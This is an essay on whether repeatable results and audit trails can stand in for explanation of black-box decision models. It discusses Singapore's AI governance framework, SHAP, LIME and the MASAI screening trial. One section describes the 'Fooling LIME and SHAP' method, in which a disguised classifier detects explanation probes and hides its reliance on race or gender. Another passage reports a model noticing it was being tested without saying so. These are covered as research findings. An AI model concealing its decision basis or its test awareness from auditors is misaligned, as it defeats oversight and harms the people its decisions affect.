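# Can repeatable results and audit trails replace explanation as grounds for trusting black-box decision models?

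## The proposal to use repeatability where explanation is not possible

A decision model produces an output that decides, or helps to decide, something about a case, such as whether a bank lends, whether an agency pays a benefit, which applicants get an interview, or which patient sees a specialist first. Some decision models are simple enough to work through on paper. With a black-box model, people cannot follow how the input leads to the output, either because the model is too complex (a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, for example) or because its owner keeps it secret. People then usually demand an explanation, meaning an account of why the model gave a particular output or of how it works in general.

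Suppose a bank declines a woman's application for a $20,000 loan and she asks why. The loan officer can see only that the model scored her application at 0.37 and that the bank lends at 0.40 and above. The bank's data scientists cannot tell her much more, because the score depends on several hundred inputs that interact in ways nobody on the team can put into words. The bank could run her application again and get the same score, and it could produce a log with the date, the data, the version of the model and the name of the manager who approved that version. Even if all of this were accurate, she would still not know why the bank turned her down. The open question is whether it would give her, an auditor or the bank's regulator a good reason to trust the decision.

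### What Singapore's framework recommends

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) cautiously accepts repeatable results and audit trails as a replacement for explanation. Its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020), a voluntary guide for organisations that deploy AI at scale, covers the subject in paragraphs 3.25 to 3.44. The passage begins with seven measures that can make algorithms more transparent: explainability, repeatability, robustness, regular tuning, reproducibility, traceability and auditability. The PDPC asks organisations to identify the features that affect people most and choose the measures that will do most to build trust, rather than apply all seven everywhere.

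It also ranks the measures. Explainability, robustness (coping with faulty or unexpected input) and regular tuning (refreshing the model on new data) are essential enough that organisations could build them into deployment to varying extents. Reproducibility, traceability and auditability take more resources and may matter only for particular features or scenarios. Repeatability is included in the essential group only in a parenthesis, as a substitute for explainability "when using models that are not easily explained".

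The ranking puts audit trails in the lower group because they come under traceability. A bank could therefore follow the ranking, document that its model gives the same score twice, and treat the audit trail as optional. Repeatability is the only measure that PDPC names as a substitute for explanation. Anyone who also wants audit trails, controlled changes and oversight of data and staff has to assemble them from several parts of the framework.

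In paragraph 3.30, PDPC says that organisations that cannot practicably achieve explainability "given the state of technology" can consider documenting the repeatability of the model's results. It concedes that "repeatability (of results) is not equivalent to explainability (of algorithm)", but holds that some assurance of consistent performance could give users more confidence. This fallback covers only models that are too complex to explain. PDPC discusses secrecy separately in paragraph 3.29, where it accepts that publishing a fraud-detection algorithm may help fraudsters but does not offer repeatability as compensation.

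The bank also has other options before it falls back on repeatability. It can explain what part the score plays in the lending process even if it cannot explain the score. It can also use what PDPC calls supplementary explanation tools, such as a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the black box. These tools produce post hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has given its output. Their main weakness is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. PDPC notes that no single comprehensive technical solution exists.

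### What the measures mean

PDPC defines repeatability as a system acting or deciding in the same way each time it is in the same situation. The bank can test this internally by rerunning its own system and checking that it gets 0.37 again. To test reproducibility, an independent team uses the bank's documentation to apply the same method and tries to reach the same results. PDPC suggests giving that team replication files that retrace each step of the model's development. This is a much harder test because the documentation has to be good enough for outsiders to work from.

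The declined applicant might first ask for a rerun of her own decision, which neither term quite covers. Replay means rerunning one past decision with the model version, inputs and settings that produced it. A bank can pass a repeatability test with today's model and still be unable to replay a refusal from March, if it has retuned the model since and kept no copy. The framework encourages retuning by putting regular tuning in the same essential group as repeatability. Under repeatability, PDPC does advise organisations to identify and account for changes over time, but the aim is to keep models relevant rather than to keep old decisions rerunnable.

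A model is traceable, on the framework's definition, if its decisions, and the datasets and processes behind them, are on record in a form that people can easily understand. Put more simply, traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the data, model version, settings and people behind it. The main tool is an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what the system did, what people changed in it and who authorised the change. PDPC also suggests a "black box recorder" that captures all input data, as in a self-driving car. (The name is unfortunate. The recorder has nothing to do with black-box models, as a footnote points out.)

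Auditability is a system's readiness to have its algorithms, data and design processes assessed, so a system can be auditable even if no one has audited it. PDPC reserves full algorithm audits, which aim to discover how an algorithm actually operates, for cases where a regulator requests one as part of a forensic investigation.

A bank could satisfy every definition above and still lack two other properties, reliability and differentiation. Reliability is how often a system's outputs are right in the conditions where it is used. Differentiation is how much its answers differ from case to case. A model that declined every applicant would be perfectly repeatable but would not differentiate at all.

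### The idea before and after 2020

The fallback dates from the first edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), published that January, which had a shorter list of concepts, consisting of explainability, repeatability and traceability. It conceded more bluntly than the 2020 version that documentation of repeatability was "not an equivalent alternative to explainability", and said consistency could offer users "a certain degree of confidence". By 2020 this had become "a larger degree of confidence". The commission gave no evidence for the stronger wording, though it would be unwise to conclude much from one changed adjective.

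Both editions place counterfactual fairness testing under repeatability, which is about whether the same input gives the same result twice. A counterfactual fairness test compares different inputs: the bank changes the applicant's race or gender in the data and checks that the decision stays the same. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019), written by Singapore data scientists, AI researchers and academics, asked the commission to give fairness testing its own paragraph. The group added that the test matters even when a model never sees race, because other variables can stand in for it, as language often does in Singapore. It also proposed letting the public query part of the system and test the answers for fairness, and it wanted consumers to be able to challenge decisions. The second edition kept the fairness test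 under repeatability and did not add public testing to the paragraph, but it did recommend a channel for contesting certain decisions.

Singapore has since published frameworks for newer kinds of AI that build on the 2020 text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, published in 2024 by the AI Verify Foundation, the body behind Singapore's AI Verify testing toolkit, describes the 2020 principles as still relevant. But it also says that existing large models "lack interpretability and may not be consistently reproducible". This is a problem for PDPC's proposal to use repeatability when nobody can explain a model, because some of the most prominent models of that kind may not deliver consistent results either. The 2024 framework still mentions reproducibility in a footnote, as something that outside testers could consider after robustness and fairness.

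In January 2026 the government added a framework for AI agents, systems that plan and act over several steps. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as building on the 2020 foundations. By May the Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is also designated as the PDPC, had published a revised version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Its executive summary calls for traceable actions, human approval at significant checkpoints and continuous monitoring, but does not mention repeatability. The revised framework also recommends change management, commonly called change control, because small changes to a complex system can have outsized effects. Change control sets rules for recording, testing and approving changes to code, models, prompts or thresholds before use.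 The 2020 list of seven measures had no separate entry for change control.

A bank in Singapore also faces guidelines for the financial sector. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, opened a consultation on AI guidelines for all financial institutions (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025). The final version makes institutions accountable for AI that others develop or operate for them (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026), so the bank could not send the declined applicant to its software vendor. Firms have until 7 October 2027 to comply (Compliance Week, *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight*, 2026).

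### The European wording

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI made a related proposal in its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of April 2019. The group accepted that a particular output cannot always be explained, and used the term "black box" for such cases. It wrote that other measures may then be necessary, such as "traceability, auditability and transparent communication on system capabilities". It also required the system as a whole to respect fundamental rights, a condition that PDPC's paragraph lacks.

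Repeatability is missing from those examples. The European group covered reproducibility separately, under technical robustness, and defined it as a system behaving the same way when an experiment is repeated under the same conditions, which is close to what PDPC calls repeatability. The European group turns first to records and audits, which Singapore puts in its lower, optional group. The European choice seems better for the declined applicant, since a record of her case gives an outsider something to examine, while a second score of 0.37 mostly confirms the first. One text may have influenced the other. Auditability first appears in Singapore's list in 2020, and the foreword to PDPC's second edition credits feedback from taking part in the European group, among other bodies.

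### How much the proposal claims

People who defend records and repeatability for black-box models may be making any of three claims. The strong claim is that these can replace explanation, so a bank with good enough records owes nobody any further explanation. The moderate claim is that they can support warranted trust where explanation is missing. The weak claim is only that they are useful additions, whether or not an explanation exists.

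PDPC explicitly rules out the strong claim. The weak claim is hard to dispute, but it does not give a bank grounds to rely on a model it cannot explain. The main disagreement is about the moderate claim, and it depends on what "warranted" means. The applicant may feel reassured because the log looks official, but she would feel the same if the model were bad. Trust is warranted when it is based on evidence that the system deserves it.

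The framework's case for repeatability is mostly about whether people feel confident in the system. One of its two stated objectives is to build stakeholder confidence, organisations are to choose the measures that build trust most effectively, and repeatability is supposed to make users more confident. Nothing in paragraph 3.30 connects a repeatable score with a correct one. PDPC does use the word "trustworthiness" when discussing reproducibility and auditability, which both let outsiders check the system, and that is closer to what the moderate claim needs. Anyone who holds the moderate claim still has to show that a given record or test is evidence that the model deserves reliance.

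### Five jobs that explanations do

Whether something can replace an explanation also depends on what the explanation was for. Explanations have at least five uses, and different people need them for different ones.

| Job | In the case of the declined applicant | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Discovering that the system read her monthly income as her annual income, or that the model learned a false pattern | Developers, model validators, internal auditors |
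| Reconstructing what happened | Establishing which data, model version, settings and people produced the refusal | Auditors, complaints staff, investigators, courts |
| Contesting a decision | Giving her enough to argue that the refusal was wrong, and a reviewer enough to judge the argument | The applicant, her advisers, the reviewer |
| Justifying the decision rule | Showing that the bank has good grounds for refusing people on this basis at all | The bank's board, regulators, the public |
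| Showing what would change the outcome | Telling her how much less debt would have got her the loan | The applicant |

The framework touches on all five without listing them. PDPC recommends traceability partly for troubleshooting and for investigating why a model made a prediction, and auditability partly because it demonstrates "the justifiability of outcomes". It also calls for ways for consumers to correct their data and, for some decisions, contest the result. For the last of the five, it suggests telling a person "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower", or pointing to people with similar profiles. In the first edition, those people had received a different decision, so the applicant could look for what set them apart from her. In the second, they had received a similar decision, which shows that the bank is consistent but doesn't help her see what to change.

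In practice, records can do one of these jobs and fail at another. A complete file might show that the bank refused the applicant because of a high score on one risk factor, without showing whether lenders ought to use that factor. The strong claim would need records and repeatability to do all five jobs. The moderate claim can survive some failures, but it is also limited, because some of the jobs are not about trust. The applicant might trust the bank completely, with good reason, and still need to know what to do before she applies again.

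## How black-box models are explained, and how far the explanations can be trusted

The bank that declined the applicant cannot put its model into words, but it could still give her an explanation. Post hoc explanation methods work on almost any model, even one whose inner workings nobody understands. For a loan decision, two kinds matter most. Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs, so the bank can tell her how much her debt counted against her. Counterfactual explanation finds a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Both kinds have serious faults, but repeatable results and audit trails should be compared with them, because no one can supply a perfect account of the model.

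### Feature attribution

One popular form of attribution uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the applicant's score and some reference score.

Suppose the model used only debt and income, and that someone with average debt and average income scores 0.60. The declined applicant scored 0.37, which leaves a gap of −0.23 to share out. The bank runs the model on every mixture of her values and the average ones:

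| Debt | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0.60 |
| Hers | Average | 0.45 |
| Average | Hers | 0.50 |
| Hers | Hers | 0.37 |

The effect of her debt depends on whether it is added before or after her income. If debt is added first, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.45, a change of −0.15. If income is already included, adding debt lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.37, a change of −0.13. The Shapley value of her debt is the average of the two changes, −0.14. The same calculation for income gives −0.10 and −0.08, which average −0.09. The two Shapley values add up to −0.23, the total change in the score.

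For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the full set of inputs and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have reference values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S go in before i.

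Each extra input doubles the number of mixtures. Twenty inputs already give 1,048,576 of them, and the bank's several hundred are hopeless. KernelSHAP, part of a widely used toolkit called SHAP, therefore runs a sample of the mixtures and estimates the values from those. LIME, SHAP's main rival, makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights in that sum are the attributions. (Gradient methods skip the reruns. They read from inside the model how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each input, which takes access that an outside auditor may not have.)

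Even exact Shapley values can fail to show what an applicant would have to change to be accepted. One model might refuse anyone with high debt or a short job history, and another only people with both. If an applicant has both, the attributions are the same for each model, with half the refusal assigned to debt and half to job history. But she would have to fix both problems to be accepted by the first model, and only one to be accepted by the second. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, makes the general point that scores for single features cannot distinguish between these two kinds of rule.

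### Counterfactual explanation

To find a statement like PDPC's example about 15% lower debt, the bank changes the applicant's record a little at a time and reruns the model until the score reaches the cutoff of 0.40. Here is a small search over two inputs:

| | Income as stated | Income 5% higher | Income 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt as stated | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Debt 5% lower | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
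| Debt 10% lower | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Debt 15% lower | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The search took eleven reruns after the original run, and five of the altered records would have got the loan. Which of the five is nearest to the real record depends on how the bank measures distance. If it adds up the percentage changes, cutting debt by 15% ties with cutting debt by 10% while raising income by 5%. If it prefers to change as few things as possible, cutting debt alone is nearest. If it uses straight-line distance, the combined change is nearest, at about 11 against 15. So the advice the applicant receives depends partly on a distance measure that has nothing to do with the lending model.

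Still, whichever answer she gets is true of the model, because the bank ran that record and saw the result. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), which uses a German loan dataset among others, treats such edits and counterfactuals as inherently faithful for the same reason. But the 15% holds only for the model version the bank ran, and it assumes that nothing else in the record changes. Paying off a credit card might also change how much of her credit limit she uses, which may be another input. A counterfactual also doesn't explain why debt should count as much as it does.

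Both SHAP and counterfactual search depend on running one unchanged model repeatedly. In the table, a difference of 0.01 decides whether the applicant would have got the loan, so if the score drifted by that much between identical runs, the bank could not tell her whether a 15% cut was enough. Delaunay's attributions used up to 512 altered versions of each text, run on models that returned identical outputs for identical requests. On the faster models, a full set took between 13 and 54 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

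This complicates PDPC's proposal. A bank that can rerun an application and get 0.37 again can also lower the debt figure and rerun it, so it is hard to see how it could be unable to tell the applicant what would have changed the outcome. Its only excuse for offering only repeatable results would be that the available explanations are too unreliable to give to people, and a good deal of evidence supports this for attributions.

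### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the denial according to one explanation but weighed against it according to another.

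The team then measured the problem by running six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods) on the same cases. One dataset was COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the features for more than one defendant. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, perhaps because it has 20 features and COMPAS only seven. On images, however, LIME and KernelSHAP shared about 95% of their top features. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to practitioners and asked how they resolved such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or didn't know.

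Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A gradient method measures the effect of a tiny change in debt, while a Shapley value compares the applicant's debt with the average. If her debt is so high that paying off a little would not help, a small gradient and a large Shapley value can both be correct. The disagreement becomes a problem when the bank has to write her a letter with a short list of reasons. The bank can pick the method whose list it likes best, and she cannot tell that another method would have produced a different list.

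Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that agreement between explanation methods is a good sign but not a sufficient one, since all the methods might give the same wrong explanation. On their view, the bank could not rely on agreement alone. Each method would first have to pass a consistency test of its own, by giving compatible explanations for cases that are relevantly alike. They call the underlying difficulty the ground-truth problem, because for a real black-box model there is usually no correct explanation to check the others against.

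### How a lender could hide a forbidden input

The discussion so far has assumed an honest bank. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest one could manipulate the explanations. Both methods rely on altered records, and the attack exploits the fact that many of these do not describe realistic people. For example, a random change might produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

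They built a classifier in two parts. A detector first predicts whether an incoming record is real or an altered copy. The classifier then bases its decision solely on a forbidden feature (race, or gender for the loan data) if the record looks real, and on a harmless feature if it looks altered. LIME and SHAP test the model mostly on altered records, so their explanations show the harmless feature.

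On German Credit, where the real decisions depended only on gender, LIME pointed to the loan rate as a percentage of income for 91% of the test applicants, and SHAP stopped ranking gender first for 85%. On COMPAS, the attack displaced race from first place in 100% of cases for LIME and 84% for SHAP. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool when the harmless part used two features. The disguised classifier that fooled SHAP made the same decision as the openly biased one for only 80% of German Credit applicants, whereas the version that fooled LIME matched it every time.

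These classifiers were deliberate fakes, so the rates don't estimate how often real lenders do this. The result matters most for an auditor who can only query the model from outside. Someone with the source code would probably notice a component for detecting altered data, so good records could expose what an attribution hides. Slack and colleagues did not try PDPC's fairness test, which changes only the gender on real applications. It might also have caught the loan classifier, because most of the edited applications would still look real.

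### Tests of faithfulness in 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have put a lot of work into measuring faithfulness, but the measurements also disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency tests whether the model's output is preserved when only the features named in the explanation are kept, and comprehensiveness tests whether the output falls when those features are removed.

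Suppose a model refuses anyone with high debt or a short job history, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only debt is perfectly sufficient, because high debt alone leads to a refusal. But it scores zero on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse the applicant for the short job history if the debt were removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures and a third can disagree about which of two explanations is better. They argue that whoever uses a measure must justify it for the setting, and they do not name one as the best. Their worked example is the notices in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for a denial.

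Explanation methods can be tested more cleanly on models where the true importance of each input is known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so their true importance can be read directly. It compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. KernelSHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME levelled off at about 0.63 however many samples it had, and its top ten features included only about six of the true top ten, which is poor for telling an applicant the main reasons for a decision. The SHAP result looks usable, although it measures importance across the whole dataset rather than in one person's case.

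Delaunay's November 2026 audit comes closer to individual decisions. It covers seven small decision models that read a text and return probabilities rather than written answers. Delaunay planted rules in their instructions, such as one that any medical note containing the word "saffron" counts as an emergency, whatever the symptoms. The notes described routine complaints, so if a model followed the rule, the code word was the reason for its answer.

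When a single code word triggered the rule, every method found it almost every time. When either of two words was enough, removing one word at a time barely changed the output, because the other word still triggered the rule. Only 64% of the words that this simple method ranked highest were real triggers. LIME's figure was 74%, falling to 49% with three interchangeable words, while SHAP's stayed between 97% and 99%. The samples were small, with six cases per type of rule for each model, but the pattern is what one would expect when any one of several words is enough. This weakness matters because real decisions often have several reasons, each sufficient on its own.

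Knowing which words mattered to the model was still not enough to predict its answers on new cases. Delaunay asked four other language models to forecast one decision model's answers on 55 new cases. The largest got 80% right both with no explanation and with ordinary SHAP scores. It got 98% right when the explanation also indicated whether pairs of words duplicated or reinforced each other. Ten of the cases contained only one of the two words that a rule required together, and on these the largest forecaster went from none right to all ten. A second forecaster improved about as much, but the other two hardly improved.

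Results from other settings are mixed. No attribution method performed best throughout the tabular-data benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026). *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the measured effects of intervening on each one. In the simpler of two set-ups, the correlation was about 0.26 for the size of the effect and close to zero for its direction. An explanation that gets the direction wrong could lead someone to make the opposite change from the one they need. SHAP seems reasonably good at identifying important inputs to a fairly simple model, but that does not justify the same confidence in its use on large language models without a separate test.

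### What language models write about their own answers

A language model can write out its reasons in plain English, but those reasons are more output from the same model and may leave out what actually produced the answer. A lending assistant could give an applicant's debt as the reason for declining her when the deciding factor was her postcode. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that reasoning models do so in only 25% to 39% of cases. That figure is second-hand, so it is best taken as a rough indication.

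On at least one task, post hoc methods explain a model's decisions more faithfully than the model itself does. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found this in every comparison, using models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. When a language model explains a different model, such as one used in lending, it may also rely on what usually matters in lending. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* tests for this by removing the loan amount from a German Credit model and retraining it. Any explainer that still cites the loan amount is describing lending in general rather than the model.

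Interpretability research tries to avoid the problem by studying what happens inside the network. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed to fully understand the network's mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift over the past year towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One motive is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

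Researchers have made progress on narrower goals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one model to describe a language model's internal activity in text and another to rebuild the activity from that description. During safety checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention it. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with independent methods. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

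In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that networks are far more legible than the field had believed, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the long-term outlook for explanation is much better than other researchers' recently lowered ambitions suggest. A bank would still need a way to get from thousands of legible neurons to the reasons for refusing one applicant.

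### Rudin's alternative

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models instead of black boxes that are explained afterwards. As Slack and colleagues summarise her criticism, post hoc explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model, and they present correlations instead of information about the original computation. If an explanation matched a bank's model in every case, the bank could make its decisions with the explanation and drop the model. Otherwise, some applicants are getting reasons that do not apply to them.

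The usual objection to interpretable models is that complex ones, such as deep neural networks, are often more accurate, a view that Krishna and colleagues repeat. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested this by using ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack among about 442,000 respondents to a US health survey. Their interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine, which uses a separate curve to calculate each input's contribution, then adds these up along with contributions from a few pairs of inputs. The model calculates its prediction from these contributions alone, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

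They scored each model by how often it ranked a random person who had had a heart attack above a random person who had not. The interpretable model scored 84.3%, the best black box 84.4%, and logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, 84.05%. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. All ten models had scored around 89% before the team removed two inputs that can result from heart disease already being known, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan. Every model's score then fell by about five points.

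The interpretable model was still unfair to women. At the screening threshold, it identified 89% of heart attacks in men and 75% in women, a gap almost the same as that of one of the black-box models. The team could see that sex entered the calculation through the curves for age, general health and smoking, and they nearly closed the gap by editing those curves and adjusting the baseline for each sex. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well and can also be done with a black box, so the interpretable model's advantage was that an auditor could read the correction.

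One survey with self-reported outcomes cannot settle the question for lending, and the inputs were 37 tidy variables in a table. Interpretable models for text and images are much less mature. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models designed to be interpretable from the start. Under its definition, attributions are faithful if they predict the effects of intervening on the model and if the model's training covered the kinds of altered state that the attributions rely on. The second condition is relevant to the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited, where a model behaves differently on real and altered records.

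A credit model is much closer to the health survey than to a language model. The bank can therefore check whether the state of technology really rules out an explanation, as PDPC's fallback requires. It can train an interpretable model on the same applications and measure how much accuracy it loses. It would probably have to drop many of its several hundred inputs, since an applicant or a loan officer could not follow a sum of several hundred curves either. If the loss were a tenth of a percentage point, as in the survey, the bank would be using a black box by choice, and it should give the applicant a better reason than the state of technology.

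## The argument that reliability can justify trust without explanation

Suppose the bank finds that an interpretable model would be much less accurate, and keeps its black box. It can still argue that the declined applicant has reason to trust the score, because people rely on many things they cannot explain. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too. That is much less likely if an unreliable machine made the good cup by luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works in either case.

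Computational reliabilism applies this idea to computers. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018). Durán and Jongsma then extended it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends it to machine learning in science more generally.

### The argument step by step

1. People cannot check every step of a complex computation. It has too many steps for anyone to follow in a reasonable time.
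2. A belief can be justified by the process that produced it, as long as that process tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Philosophers call this view process reliabilism.
3. A person is therefore justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it reached that output.
4. People can find out whether an algorithm is reliable from evidence outside it, such as tests of its results. Durán calls these pieces of evidence reliability indicators.
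5. So people can be justified in believing the output of a black box without an explanation.

On Goldman's version of the second step, a loan officer could be justified in believing the score without any evidence that the model is reliable, provided that it is. That would not give the applicant warranted trust, which has to rest on evidence. Durán and Formanek address this by requiring anyone who calls a system reliable to give reasons for trusting the methods behind that judgement. For example, a simulation that needs random numbers is only as good as the program that generates them. Each method then has to be justified by another, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

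In his 2025 chapter, Durán treats reliability as necessary as well as sufficient for justified belief in an algorithm's output, so even a perfect explanation would not justify believing an unreliable algorithm. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) supports part of this by pointing out that a faithful explanation describes what a model computes, not whether the model is right about the world. The bank could show the applicant exactly how much each input contributed to her score, and the model could still be bad at predicting who repays.

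### What counts as evidence of reliability

The three works list different indicators:

| Work | Indicators of reliability |
|---|---|
| Durán and Formanek, on simulations | Verification and validation; robustness analysis; a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations; expert knowledge |
| Durán and Jongsma, on medical AI | The same four, with the most attention to expert knowledge; transparency as a possible addition |
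| Durán, on algorithms in science | Technical performance; scientific practice, including expert knowledge and links to established theory; social scrutiny, including debate, testing and replicability of results |

Verification checks that the software correctly carries out the intended calculation, and validation compares its results with the world. The bank would verify that its code computes the score as designed, then validate the model by checking whether people with high scores repay more often. Robustness analysis asks whether several differently built models reach the same result, which would suggest that the result does not depend on one model's quirks. (PDPC uses "robustness" in a different sense.)

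Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic, and they put more weight on verification and validation. Durán and Jongsma nevertheless concentrate on expert knowledge, since doctors make the final decisions in medicine. None of the three works explains how to weigh the indicators against one another, so a bank with good validation results and sceptical experts could not use the theory to decide whether to trust its model.

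Durán does not think high accuracy is enough to justify trusting a model. His main example is a neural network that computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 ID photos. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on the ranking measure used in the heart-attack survey. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing, so it had not merely memorised the photos. Durán still denies that its output could justify calling anyone a criminal. The network had no connection to what researchers know about crime, and crime depends on laws and social circumstances that do not show in a face.

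To show that a lending model fits what economists know about default, a bank would have to know something about which patterns the model uses, and that is close to having an explanation. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) makes a similar argument about generative models in science. Computational reliabilism, it argues, must either include information about the nature and source of a model's errors, and so deal with the model's opacity, or remain inadequate for rigorous science.

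Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency only moves the problem, because if a second algorithm explains the first, people need a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque. The evidence on LIME and SHAP partly supports this. But the argument does not apply to a counterfactual, which the bank can confirm by running the lending model itself, or to an interpretable model, which needs no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent. As the philosophers Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) noticed in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, they call transparency both unnecessary for trust and "necessary, although not sufficient" for it in the same article.

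### London's argument from medicine

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine it can matter more to verify that a system gives accurate results than to explain how it reaches them. He was answering critics who want a system to justify its advice in terms of causes and medical principles. Medicine often lacks a dependable account of causes, and doctors have used treatments on good trial evidence before anyone knew how they worked. A plausible mechanism can also mislead, because a treatment that ought to work in theory may fail in patients.

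People used aspirin long before they understood how it works. Véliz and colleagues accept the comparison with black-box algorithms up to a point, but they note two differences. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Aspirin's mechanism is also a fact of nature, whereas people decide how an algorithm works. The second difference matters a good deal for lending, because the bank may have had a more understandable model available.

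### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial shows what good evidence without explanation can look like. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national breast screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

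The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening may have missed these cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

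| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The team had set out to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below 1.20, so the trial met that goal. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It did show higher sensitivity at the same specificity, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

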